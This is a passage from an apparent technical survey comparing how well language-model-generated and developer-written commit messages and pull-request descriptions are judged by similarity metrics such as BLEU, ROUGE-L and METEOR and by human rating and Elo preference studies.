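| Commit message and diff | Similarity in meaning between the real message and one that a model wrote from the diff | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Judge's rating of the commit message | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored it out of 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Pull-request description and commit messages | Similarity in meaning between the two texts | 0.86 | 0.88 |

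All the differences were statistically significant, though the last was small. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe individual commits better than people do but are worse at summarizing a whole pull request.

The study can't show whether agents or people write better descriptions, because the two groups described different kinds of changes. New features made up 43% of the agents' pull requests and 28% of the people's. After bug fixes, the agents' next most common work was documentation and tests, while the people's was routine upkeep and changes to the build system. The agents' pull requests were also smaller, with a median of one commit and three files, compared with two commits and four files for the people's. Almost two-thirds of the agents' pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex, so the results for agents mostly reflect that one agent.

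The score for commit messages and diffs also depends on the output of another model. To represent each diff in words, Pham and Ghaleb had CodeT5, an older model adapted for this task, write a message from it, and then measured how close the real message came. They call this approximation "not ideal" but reasonable. An error by CodeT5 would lower the score of an accurate message. CodeT5 also saw only the diff, so a developer who explained the change with something they had learned from a user could lose points for it. A gap of 0.04 is too small to rule out such lost points as the cause.

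Pham and Ghaleb also acknowledge that GPT-4o may favor text written by models. Even if it doesn't, medians of 4 and 2 out of 10 are poor scores for both groups, and the comparison uses developers' original commit messages, the weakest human baseline.

The score for whole pull requests compares two texts by the same author without checking either against the code, so a false claim repeated in both would raise it. The score is also not good evidence that agents struggle to combine several commits into one summary, since at least half of the agents' pull requests had only one commit.

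AIDev could support a fairer test. Researchers could give a model the diff and linked issue for each of the 6,618 human pull requests and compare the description it writes with the person's. Comparing agents with people within each type of task would take less work but be a weaker improvement, since the changes would still differ in size and difficulty. For the agents' own pull requests, researchers would have to commission human descriptions. The writers would need to see the request that the agent received, or they would have to guess the reason for the change, as a model would.

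## What does similarity to the human message measure?

The easiest way to use a benchmark's reference message is with a reference-based metric, a score that a program computes by comparing the generated description with the reference, without using the diff. Xiong and colleagues still reported such metrics in 2026, alongside human ratings. The metrics define similarity differently, so they can rank the same messages differently.

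### Counting shared words

BLEU comes from research on machine translation. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it as a stand-in for skilled human judges when researchers need quick or frequent evaluations. It starts with four precisions. The precision pₙ is the share of the generated message's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, for sequences of one, two, three and four words. BLEU combines them and applies a brevity penalty (BP):

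BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If the generated message has c words and the reference has r, the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without the penalty, a generator could score well by writing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without other words in between:

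precision = LCS / c

recall = LCS / r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table below gives the scores for the descriptions of the invoice commit, using the developer's "fix invoice timeout" as the reference and ignoring capitals and punctuation. The last column uses smoothed BLEU, which adds one to the numerator and denominator of p₂, p₃ and p₄.

| Generated description | Accurate? | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4 | Smoothed BLEU-4 |
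|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A: "Raise the invoice fetch timeout from 5 to 30 seconds" | Yes | 2/10 | 2/3 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Message B: "fix invoice rounding" | No | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Message C: message A plus "because the payment provider slowed down" | Reason unsupported | 2/16 | 2/3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.08 |
| "invoice fetch: 30s timeout, no retry" | Yes | 2/6 | 2/3 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.23 |

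The false message scores highest on every metric that distinguishes the four descriptions. All four share two words with the reference, so their recall is the same, but the true ones have lower precision because they include details that the developer left out. ROUGE-L also gives every word the same weight, so omitting "fix" from message A lowers its score as much as omitting "timeout", the one word that identifies the problem, from message B.

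Unsmoothed BLEU-4 is zero for all four because a three-word reference contains no four-word sequence to match, so even an exact copy of the developer's message would score zero.

A better reference helps only a little. Against the expert's rewrite from the previous section ("Allow 30 s for invoice fetches, since large invoices take 20 s to render. Stop retrying failed requests."), message A has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.14 and message B has 0.10. Message A now correctly ranks higher, but its only two matching words are "invoice" and "to", and the "to" matches by coincidence.

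### Giving credit for different wording

METEOR matches single words, and it accepts words with the same stem as well as synonyms. "Update change" and "Updated changes" share no exact word, but METEOR treats them as matching. It combines precision and recall, then takes off a penalty for scattered matches:

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³

A chunk is a run of adjacent words that match adjacent words in the reference. In message A, "fetch" separates "invoice" from "timeout", so the two matched words form two chunks and the penalty halves the score. In message B, "fix invoice" is a single chunk, so the penalty is 6%.

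CIDEr, a metric designed for image captions, gives more weight to word sequences that are rare across the collection. A word like "fix" appears in so many commit messages that it would count for little, which would probably narrow the gap between messages A and B.

Two newer metrics compare meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. BERTScore gives each word an embedding that depends on its context. It computes precision by matching each word in the generated message to the closest word in the reference, computes recall by matching in the other direction, and combines the two into an F1 score. Sentence-embedding similarity, often computed with the model Sentence-BERT (SBERT), gives each whole message one embedding and measures the angle between the two.

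Embeddings can capture that "redundant" and "duplicated" are close in meaning, but two texts can be about the same thing and contradict each other. Suppose message A is the reference and a model writes "Raise the invoice fetch timeout from 30 to 5 seconds". The model has swapped the two numbers, yet the message's ROUGE-L F1 is 0.80, and an embedding metric would probably also score it highly because almost every word is the same.

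### Three formulas with one name

By 2021, researchers had been reporting at least three different formulas for commit messages as "BLEU". Tao and colleagues compared them. One, from a translation toolkit called Moses, has no smoothing. B-Norm ignores capitalization and adds one to the counts, as in the last column of the table above. B-CC keeps capitalization and replaces each count of matches with an average of the neighboring counts. These are three of their examples, scored out of 100:

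| Reference | Generated | Moses | B-Norm | B-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix merge conflicts" | "fix merge conflicts" | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| "Fix typo" | "Fix typo in core-validation.adoc" | 0 | 20 | 13 |
| "Remove dead code." | "[GR-19154] Remove unused code." | 0 | 19 | 13 |

Short messages cause most of the problems. More than 17% of the messages in MCMD have fewer than five tokens, and the Moses version of BLEU gives such messages a score near zero whatever the model writes. The choice of formula also changed which generator scored higher. On Jiang's dataset, PtrGNCMsg scored above Jiang's own translator on the Moses version (35.4 to 34.0) but below it on B-Norm (29.9 to 31.1).

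To choose between the formulas, Tao and colleagues took 100 generated messages on which the three versions disagreed strongly and had three experienced programmers score them from 0 to 4. The Spearman correlation with these human scores was 0.20 for the Moses version, 0.54 for B-CC and 0.62 for B-Norm, so they recommended B-Norm. The generators they tested are now obsolete, but B-Norm is still in use. Both *KADEL* (2024), which introduces a commit-message generator, and *Brevity is the Soul of Wit* (2025), which shortens diffs before a model describes them, use it on the grounds that it agrees best with human judgments of message quality.

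The raters, though, scored how similar the generated message was to the reference, from 0 for no similarity to 4 for identical meaning. They did not score how well either message described the diff, so a rater could not give message A full marks, however accurate it is, because it does not mean the same as "fix invoice timeout".

### Moderate correlations, but with what?

Other tests of the metrics have given more favorable results. Dey, Vinayakarao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Commit Message Generation*, reused Tao's 100 pairs and human scores. BLEU-4 correlated with the human scores at 0.71, ROUGE-L at 0.73 and METEOR at 0.75. The paper's own metric, Log-MNEXT, reached 0.83. It is a version of METEOR that ignores capitalization and punctuation and has no penalty for identical messages.

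Dey and colleagues used the 100 pairs to decide which features a metric should have and then tested Log-MNEXT on the same pairs, so 0.83 is probably optimistic. Their BLEU result also conflicts with Tao's. On the same messages and ratings, unsmoothed BLEU had a correlation of 0.71 in one paper and 0.20 in the other. Smoothing made the agreement much better in Tao's paper but slightly worse in Dey's. Differences in software may explain the conflict. When a precision is zero, some programs replace it with a tiny positive number, which keeps messages in a sensible order, while others give every such message a score of exactly zero.

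More importantly, the target was still similarity. A correlation of 0.75 here means that METEOR measures resemblance to the reference fairly well, as intended, but not that messages with high METEOR scores describe the change well. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025), which covers the related task of describing a piece of code, tests metrics separately against people's ratings of similarity and overall quality.

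### Testing the metrics against ratings of quality

Zeng and colleagues ran the more relevant test for commit messages. They used 400 Python and Java commits from CommitBench, with one generated message for each. Six experienced developers rated the "what" and "why" content of every message against the change. The researchers then computed six metrics, using the commit's original human-written message as the reference, and correlated each metric with the ratings.

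They repeated the analysis on the 236 commits whose original message scored at least 2.5 out of 4 for "what" content, to see how much of the problem came from poor references. The table shows Spearman correlations.

| Metric | "What", all 400 | "What", 236 with good references | "Why", all 400 | "Why", 236 with good references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
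| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| CIDEr | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| SBERT | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

For comparison, the ratings of any two of the six developers had a correlation above 0.6. METEOR comes closest to that for "what" content, and only with good references. BLEU is nearly useless for ranking individual messages, even with good references, partly because its inventors designed it to score whole collections of text. Jiang and colleagues gave the same reason in 2017 for adding a human study to their own BLEU scores. The software may also have contributed. Zeng and colleagues used a library whose BLEU has no smoothing by default, so many of the 400 messages probably scored exactly zero and couldn't be ranked against each other.

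The embedding metrics did no better than METEOR, although they are better at recognizing paraphrases. Different wording is therefore only part of the problem.

None of the metrics tracked the quality of the stated reasons. Even METEOR reached only 0.20, and 0.27 with good references. The 0.27 doesn't show what would happen if every reference gave a good reason, because Zeng and colleagues selected the 236 references only for their "what" content, and many may have had no "why" for a generated message to match.

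About a fifth of the generated messages were deliberately bad. Most of the others had scored well for "what" content in a pilot, so the researchers told the models to write some poor ones to widen the range of quality. A wider range usually makes ranking easier, so the metrics might do worse on messages from strong current models, which differ less in quality.

### Why good messages get low scores

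Zeng and colleagues then read the cases in which people and METEOR disagreed most. They found 101 messages with high human ratings for "what" content and low METEOR scores, and one message with the opposite pattern. They sorted the disagreements into four causes, and some messages had more than one:

| Cause | Messages | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic divergence | 45 | Both messages are valid but describe the change from different angles |
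| Low-quality reference | 32 | The developer's message is vague or incomplete, such as "fix a bug" |
| Different words or style | 22 | Both messages mean the same but share few words |
| Demanding reference | 11 | The developer's message has reasons and details that the generated one lacks |

In one case of semantic divergence, the developer wrote "Added hash_create option so hashes can create new threads", which gives the purpose of the new option. The model wrote "Add hash_create parameter to add_comment and update process_hashes call", which names the edited code. The messages share little besides the option's name, but a reader could learn something useful from either. In a case of different wording, the developer wrote "[Tiny]Remove duplicated assignment" and the model wrote "Remove redundant GcsClient instantiation".

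Fixing one of these causes can worsen another. Replacing the 32 low-quality references with better ones would make demanding references more common, because a fuller reference contains more that a sound generated message can leave out. Several references per commit would help with differences in wording and angle if their writers approached the change independently, because a generated message would need to resemble only one of them.

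The split of 101 to 1 is weaker evidence than it looks that METEOR almost never overrates a message. The cut-offs for "high" and "low" are probably points on the scales, so that any METEOR score below about 0.3 counted as low. If they instead marked the top and bottom 30% of the messages by rank, each group would contain 120 messages, and an overlap of 101 would be impossible with a positive correlation of 0.42. If the cut-offs are points on the scales, the split arises partly because people gave most of the messages high ratings while METEOR scores tend to be low.

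### Comparing generators instead of messages

A metric that ranks individual messages badly might still rank generators correctly, because errors on single messages can cancel out over thousands of commits. *AI-Driven Code Documentation* (Trigui, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) offers the best recent evidence for this. It compared three systems on 57,635 commits from CommitBench: ChatGPT with a plain prompt, DeepSeek with similar past commits added to the prompt, and a Qwen model fine-tuned on CommitBench messages. Developers also rated the three systems' messages for 100 commits, and saw the original messages only after they had finished.

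| System | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Mean human rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 0.184 | 0.326 | 0.291 | 3.77 |
| DeepSeek with similar commits | 0.216 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 4.11 |
| Qwen, further trained | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.333 | 4.32 |

All the metrics ranked the three systems in the same order as the developers did. The developers rated how well each message described the change, not how much it resembled the original, so this result is more relevant than Tao's or Dey's. But a metric unrelated to quality would rank three systems correctly one time in six by chance, and the metrics are so similar that their agreement adds little evidence.

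The paper's abstract goes further, stating that BLEU is among the metrics closer to human judgment, but the results section does not support this. It reports that developers' ratings agreed much more with a metric called Adequacy than with BLEU, ROUGE-L or METEOR, and it gives no correlation coefficients for any of them. Adequacy is also reference-based, measuring the share of the reference's content words that reappear in the generated message.

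One of Trigui and colleagues' examples casts doubt on Adequacy too. The developer wrote "do not make check spelling default for now to avoid mass breakage", and a model wrote "Remove spelling check from package task prerequisites". People rated the model's message 4 out of 5, while its BLEU-2 was 0.084 and its ROUGE-L 0.105. Trigui and colleagues report an Adequacy of 0.509, but the model's message repeats only two of the seven or so content words in the developer's, which by their definition should give about 0.29.

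Similarity metrics also stop agreeing with human judgments when the generators write in different styles. Xue and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with RACE, an older generator that learns from similar past commits, on 1,132 commits from MCMD. GPT-3.5 did not beat RACE on the similarity metrics, although people who checked the messages found that it supplied "what" and "why" content more often than the developers had. On a second test set, which the researchers built so that every reference had both kinds of content, GPT-3.5 beat RACE by 31% on BLEU and 79% on METEOR.

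Filtering the references doesn't always correct the ranking. Wan and colleagues compared older tools with language models using 1,000 references that a language model had labeled as containing both "what" and "why". Their model judge also checked authenticity by looking for invented changes.

| Generator | BLEU | METEOR | Passed the authenticity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRA, a neural generator from 2022 | 5.4 | 12.4 | 69% |
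| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 21.4 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.1 | 28.2 | 99% |

FIRA scores well above GPT-4.1 on BLEU, though nearly a third of FIRA's messages failed the check. On METEOR, GPT-4.1 scores higher. Length may explain much of this difference, because BLEU measures precision and falls as a model adds detail, while METEOR also measures how much of the reference the message covers. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, found that across the wider field, metrics based on shared word sequences agree weakly with human judgments and can rank systems in the wrong order.

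Wan and colleagues still recommend reporting similarity scores, because the language models all passed at least 90% of the judge's checks, which made them hard to tell apart. But models can differ in similarity scores without differing in quality. Five of the six language models had BLEU scores between 1.5 and 2.7. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) reports that Roy and others, studying code summaries, found metrics to be an unreliable proxy for human judgment when systems differed by less than two points. If the same margin holds for commit messages, BLEU can't reliably rank those five models.

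### Where similarity is still informative

Similarity is the right thing to measure when a team wants generated messages to look like its own, with the same length, verb forms and opening labels. Some of these features have a small set of correct answers, so an exact comparison is fair. KADEL's evaluation, for example, scores the "type" and "scope" labels of Conventional Commits separately from the rest of the message, because most are a single word and sentence metrics don't work on them. Even these labels are hard to match. Wan and colleagues checked the labels of 1,160 commits and asked models to choose each commit's type from ten options. The best model agreed with the developers 64% of the time.

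A single reference message is a poor guide to the looser parts of a project's house style. "fix invoice timeout" shows only that one developer was brief on one occasion. Comparing the length, opening words and format of the generated messages with those of several hundred past messages from the project would show whether the generator had learned the project's habits, without penalizing it for mentioning the retry.

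Reference-based metrics are also useful for detecting changes in a system's output. If a team changes the prompt or the model and the average METEOR score on a fixed set of commits drops by ten points, someone should read a sample of the new messages, because the drop alone doesn't show whether they got worse or merely longer. Papineni and colleagues had a similar use in mind for BLEU, as a quick check that researchers can run often between more careful evaluations.

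An unusually high score can also mean that the model saw the commit in training. This is probably the case if a generated message repeats a long reference almost word for word, including a reason that the diff doesn't contain. Short messages such as "fix typo" can match by chance, so this check works only for references long enough that two writers would be unlikely to choose the same words.

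## What do people prefer when they judge the descriptions themselves?

People have usually preferred language models' descriptions to the developers' own, both when scoring them on a scale and when picking the better of two, mostly because the models' descriptions contain more detail. The studies agree less on how much readers value the extra detail.

### Scoring on a scale

Several research groups use a scale from the work on OMG (Omniscient Message Generator), which prompts GPT-4 to look up linked issues, pull requests and summaries of the changed code before it writes a commit message. OMG's developers chose the scale's four dimensions based on earlier research and a survey of practitioners. Raters score each dimension from 0 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

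| Dimension | What the rater considers | A high-scoring message for the invoice commit |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Does it summarize what changed and cover all the affected files? | Mentions the 30-second limit and the removed retry |
| Rationality | Does it explain the change logically and give its type, such as a fix or a new feature? | Says that it is a fix and that large invoices take 20 seconds to render |
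| Conciseness | Does it convey the essentials briefly? | Takes one or two sentences |
| Expressiveness | Is it grammatical and fluent? | Reads like ordinary English |

For CAMGen, Xiong and colleagues added "change impact explanation" (how the change affects the program's behavior) to the list. *Contextual Code Retrieval for Commit Message Generation*, an earlier paper from the same group (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), introduced the generator C3Gen and used a scale from 1 to 5 for clarity, completeness and correctness. Correctness is the only dimension in any of these lists that is specifically about whether the message is true.

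Without such a dimension, an average can reward an invented reason. Here is how a rater might plausibly score three of the invoice messages on OMG's dimensions:

| Message | Comprehensiveness | Rationality | Conciseness | Expressiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fix invoice timeout" | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Message A (timeout raised from 5 to 30 seconds) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Message C (message A plus the slow payment provider) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

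Message C comes out on top because of the one claim that nobody can support.

### OMG's original human study

*Only diff is Not Enough* (2024), which introduced OMG, reports that human evaluators rated OMG's messages on average 30.2% higher than developers' messages and 71.6% higher than those of earlier generators. Percentages like these depend on where the rating scale starts. A rise from 2.5 to 3.25 on a scale from 0 to 4 is a 30% improvement, but the same rise on a scale from 1 to 5, from 3.5 to 4.25, is only 21%.

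The developers' messages in that study were also better than the average suggests. *Consider What Humans Consider* (Li, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the OMG team, reports that the developer's message had scored at least 3 on all four dimensions for 262 of the 381 commits in the team's dataset, or 69%. The commits came from 32 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation.

Two researchers then compared OMG's messages for those 262 commits with the developers'. In 177 cases (68%), OMG's message lacked context that the developer had used. The most common gap, in 99 messages, was the goal of the change when no linked issue recorded it. For example, one developer had written "change required after plexus update", which shows that an outside component forced the change. OMG had missed something about a method that the changed code calls in 44 messages, and an unwritten project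 rule in 43. This count favors the developers because it covers only commits with good human messages and only what OMG left out.

One commit made a test skip an entry called "master". In the commit message, the developer explained that a certain method can't reach that entry. OMG's message named the file and the test and described the new condition at length, but didn't give the reason for it. A rater who saw only OMG's message might rate it highly for comprehensiveness and expressiveness and never learn that the reason was missing.

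The definition of rationality may also have helped OMG, because it favors messages that state the type of change. OMG's messages open with a label for the type, such as "Fix:", while most of the Apache developers' messages that Li and colleagues quote have no such label. In the CAMGen study, Xiong and colleagues dropped the requirement to state the type because projects don't all follow the same format.

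### Choosing between two messages

Raters use scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 2. Asking which of two messages is better avoids this problem. Researchers have compared generated messages with developers' own since at least 2014, when raters judged ChangeScribe's output against real messages from 50 commits in six projects (*On Automatically Generating Commit Messages*).

A set of pairwise choices has to be turned into a ranking, and the Elo system, which comes from chess, is a common way to do so. Each source of messages has a rating, R. When sources A and B meet, the expected score of A, which is its chance of winning, is:

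E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the match, the system updates the rating of A:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how much one match can change a rating. With K = 16, the winner of a match between two sources rated 1400 gains 8 points and the loser loses 8. A source rated 1500 has a 76% chance of beating one rated 1300, so it gains only about 4 points if it wins and loses about 12 if it loses.

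### Five developers and four sources

In *Benchmarking LLM Commit Message Generation through a Developer-centric Pairwise Preference Framework* (2026), Aguiar, Freitas and colleagues used Elo ratings to compare commit messages from the original developers, OMG, and two older generators, FIRA and NNGen. They started from OMG's dataset and recovered the code changes for 355 of its commits.

Five software developers with 2 to more than 9 years of experience acted as judges. In each match, they saw the code before and after the change and two messages with their sources hidden. They chose the better message on each of OMG's four dimensions, and then the one they would use themselves. Each criterion had 120 matches, 20 for each of the six possible pairs of sources. Every source started with an Elo rating of 1400, and K was 16. Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches, the researchers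 shuffled the results 100 times and averaged the ratings.

On overall preference, OMG finished with 1573 points, the developers with 1465, FIRA with 1444 and NNGen with 1118. The gap between OMG and the developers is 108.5 points before rounding, so the formula gives:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−108.5 / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.535) = 0.65

This matches the 65% chance of being preferred that Aguiar and colleagues report. The table below gives this chance for three pairs of sources. The overall figures for the two pairs with FIRA come from applying the same formula to the published ratings.

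| Criterion | OMG preferred to developers | OMG preferred to FIRA | Developers preferred to FIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness ("what") | 83% | 89% | 62% |
| Rationality ("why") | 85% | 88% | 56% |
| Conciseness | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| Overall choice | 65% | 68% | 53% |

These figures are predicted from the ratings, not counted from votes. In an Elo system, odds multiply along a chain of opponents, which need not be true of raw votes. On comprehensiveness, OMG's odds against the developers are about 4.9 to 1, and the developers' odds against FIRA are about 1.6 to 1. Multiplying them gives about 8 to 1, or 89%, which is the published figure for OMG against FIRA.

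Twenty matches per pair is also a small sample. If OMG had won 13 of 20 against the developers, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate would run from about 43% to 82%, which includes 50%. If all five judges voted on every match, the same win rate over 100 votes would narrow the interval to about 55% to 74%. That interval would be too narrow, because five votes on the same two messages aren't independent.

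A short tournament can also understate large differences in quality, because every source starts at the same rating and no match moves it by more than 16 points. The Bradley–Terry method, which Aguiar and colleagues mention as an alternative, fits ratings to all the results at once, so the order of matches and the choice of K don't affect them.

The developers' narrow lead over FIRA is surprising because FIRA is a much weaker generator than OMG. It suggests that the judges either found many of the developers' messages poor or had trouble telling the two apart. On average, the judges took 2 hours and 50 minutes for the 120 matches, or about 85 seconds per match, including reading the code.

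### How much does brevity count?

Aguiar and colleagues conclude that developers value conciseness but will give it up for fuller information. A win rate of 83% or 85% corresponds to a lead of roughly 275 to 300 Elo points, but OMG led by only 108 on overall choice. The most likely reason for this much smaller lead is the length of OMG's messages, because conciseness was the only criterion on which the developers' messages ranked higher.

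Readers in another survey cared less about completeness. In *Context Conquers Parameters*, Imani, Ahmed and Moshirpour (2024) tested whether an open model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that companies could run on their own machines, could replace GPT-4 in OMG. They asked ten practitioners with Java experience to compare messages for 15 commits. For each dimension, the practitioners could also answer "Identical", an option the Elo study did not offer. The practitioners found OMG's messages more comprehensive, but preferred the open model's in 39% of overall responses and OMG's in 29%.

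Both sets of messages came from language models with similar instructions, so they differed less from each other than a model's message does from a short one like "fix invoice timeout". Once a message covers the main change, further detail may add little to its appeal. If so, most of the preference for OMG's messages over developers' could come from commits where the developer left out something basic.

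### Starting from the developer's message

Li and colleagues used a language model to improve the developer's message instead of replacing it. Their system, CMO (Commit Message Optimization), has GPT-4 revise the message repeatedly, adding context from the project and keeping the versions that automatic evaluators score highest.

The study used 119 Apache commits made after the models' training data ended. Twenty-two Apache developers each ranked four messages for each of ten commits, without knowing who or what had written each message. The table shows how CMO's revisions compared with the original messages across those 220 rankings.

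| Dimension | Revision better | Equal | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 74.5% | 13.7% | 11.8% |
| Comprehensiveness | 78.2% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| Conciseness | 10.9% | 12.7% | 76.4% |
| Expressiveness | 61.4% | 25.5% | 13.1% |

As in the Elo study, the model's version did better on content and worse on brevity. Of the judges in this group of studies, these are the closest to the intended readers because they work on Apache software, although they ranked randomly chosen commits rather than their own.

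Li and colleagues also ran CMO without the developer's message, starting from a GPT-4 draft instead, and had two researchers compare the results. On rationality, both researchers preferred the version that began with the developer's message on 30 of the 119 commits and the version without it on 4. So the developer's message gave the model something useful that it had not found in the code, issues and pull requests. This is better evidence of what developers contribute than comparing a terse message with a long one, because the same model wrote both versions.

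The two researchers often disagreed, however, even though both were experienced Java programmers with the same definitions and background material. The published percentages include only the commits on which both gave the same verdict. When they compared CMO's messages with the developers' on rationality (the "why"), they agreed on just under 50% of the commits. On comprehensiveness, they agreed on about 70%.

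### When ratings and metrics disagree

The CAMGen study, from October 2026, can be used to compare human ratings directly with similarity metrics. Xiong and colleagues had three raters, two doctoral students and an industry expert, score messages for 50 commits without knowing where each message came from. The raters could browse and search the project as it stood before and after each commit, which gave them much more context than a diff. They practiced on sample messages first, then scored independently and discussed large disagreements.

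The table shows their ratings beside BLEU scores on Java commits from a larger set of 7,522 commits in three languages. CCT5 is an older model, pretrained on code changes, that the researchers retrained on developers' messages. The last three rows all use DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model released in December 2025.

| Generator | BLEU (Java) | Comprehensiveness | Rationality | Conciseness | Expressiveness |
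|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | 6.1 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 1.55 |
| CCT5 | 13.0 | 1.90 | 1.01 | 2.53 | 2.63 |
| DeepSeek, diff only | 9.7 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 3.68 |
| OMEGA, the system that Imani and colleagues built | 10.8 | 3.15 | 2.87 | 3.19 | 3.74 |
| CAMGen | 11.4 | 3.34 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 3.73 |

CCT5 has the highest BLEU score in the table, but raters rated it well below the version of DeepSeek that was given only the diff. Its training explains this well enough, since CCT5 learned to imitate how Apache developers write, and that imitation raises BLEU whether or not the message covers the change.

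Xiong and colleagues also tested which of three kinds of additional material helps the model: code that calls or depends on the changed parts, "functional" context (groups of code from across the project that together implement a feature), and similar earlier changes from the project's history along with their messages. They computed BLEU on 1,000 commits, and the raters scored 50 of these.

| What the model received | BLEU | Comprehensiveness | Rationality |
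|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 9.9 | 2.65 | 2.30 |
| Diff and dependent code | 11.0 | 2.78 | 2.41 |
| Diff and functional context | 11.0 | 3.05 | 2.73 |
| Diff and project history | 12.3 | 2.96 | 2.59 |
| Diff and all three | 13.1 | 3.34 | 3.05 |

Adding project history raised BLEU the most, but adding functional context raised the human ratings the most. Past messages show a model the project's usual phrasing, which brings its wording closer to the reference. Information about which feature a change belongs to helps the model identify the change's purpose. Functional context had only a small advantage over history in the ratings, but the advantage held when the researchers removed each kind of material from the full system and compared how far the ratings fell.

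Conciseness rose along with comprehensiveness in this study, whereas the Elo study found a trade-off between the two. Differing definitions of conciseness explain at least part of the difference. The CAMGen raters scored it by whether a message kept the necessary information and left out the irrelevant, so a short message could still lose points if its content was irrelevant.

Raters also don't seem to score the dimensions independently. NNGen copies messages that people wrote, so its grammar should be as good as theirs, but raters gave it 1.55 out of 4 for expressiveness. Expressiveness includes clarity as well as grammar, and a copied message that describes a different change is confusing. Even so, such a low score suggests that raters who have decided a message is wrong mark it down on everything. Similarly, fluency may raise a polished message's scores for content.

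The CAMGen study can't show whether the system writes better messages than developers do, because the raters saw the developer's message for each commit but did not score it. Seeing that message may also have biased them towards descriptions that resembled it.

### Scoring the developers alongside the models

C3Gen extends the prompt with code that uses the changed functions or classes, and Xiong and colleagues tested four models with and without this addition. For each of 370 commits, two raters scored nine messages in random order, eight from the models and one from the developer.

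| Source | Clarity | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3.08 | 2.69 | 3.56 |
| DeepSeek V3, diff only | 3.94 | 3.51 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4o, diff only | 4.36 | 3.98 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4.1, diff only | 4.46 | 4.43 | 4.87 |
| GPT-4.1 with C3Gen | 4.22 | 4.50 | 4.77 |

Developers' messages ranked below those from every version of every model on all three dimensions. The additional code improved completeness for all four models but made the messages less clear, perhaps because they contained more to take in.

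The gap in correctness is the hardest to accept at face value, because developers usually know what they changed and should rarely misdescribe it. The raters judged correctness against the diff, and a message about the purpose of a change can look less accurate than one that lists the edits. In one of the paper's examples, the developer wrote "Fix DAGs being deactivated as 'deleted'" (a DAG is a scheduled workflow). GPT-style messages for the same commit described a switch to relative file paths. The developer's message identifies the problem users had, but a rater with only the diff can check the file paths more easily.

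Both raters were among the paper's authors. They marked their own system down on clarity, so they show little sign of favoring it over the plain models. But authors who have read hundreds of generated messages could probably recognize the developer's, particularly when the models add labels such as "fix(dag_processing)" and the developer does not. The line-up may also have disadvantaged the developers, because a rater who has just read eight detailed descriptions of the same diff may see a short message as incomplete even if it would have seemed adequate alone.

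### Who the judges were, and what may have swayed them

All of these studies had few judges, and adding commits doesn't make up for that. Xiong and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for CAMGen's lead by repeatedly resampling the 50 commits. On comprehensiveness, CAMGen led OMEGA by 0.19 points, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.29. The interval shows how stable the lead is across commits for these three raters, but three others might have different preferences. Even after the raters had discussed their disagreements, the average correlation between their rankings was between 0.61 and 0.66 on each dimension.

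Some of the studies also share data. The Elo study and the survey by Imani and colleagues both used OMG's 381 commits, and the C3Gen and CAMGen studies both drew on the same dataset of Apache commits. The results that favor language models over developers therefore rest partly on the same developers' messages. Apache's habits, such as keeping discussion in an issue tracker and citing the issue's number, could lower developers' scores in ways that wouldn't apply to the Linux kernel.

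No study asked the people who wrote the code to judge the descriptions. Outsiders can check a description of what changed against the diff, but they can't easily tell a true reason for the change from a plausible one, so their ratings of the reasons are less trustworthy. They also read for a different purpose, since a judge with 85 seconds and no task wants the message to explain the code on the screen, while a colleague scanning a list of 200 commits wants to find one of them.

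The Elo study is also dated, since OMG uses GPT-4 and its two automatic competitors are even older. Newer models have probably widened the lead on "what" content, where GPT-4.1 already scored 4.43 out of 5 from the diff alone. The CAMGen ratings can't confirm this because they didn't compare the newest generator with human-written descriptions.

Length may account for much of the remaining preference. Models write longer messages than developers, and a longer message has more chances to mention something that a judge recognizes in the diff. Researchers could estimate this effect by adding a term for length to the Bradley–Terry method:

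log(odds that A is preferred to B) = s_A − s_B + β × (length of A − length of B)

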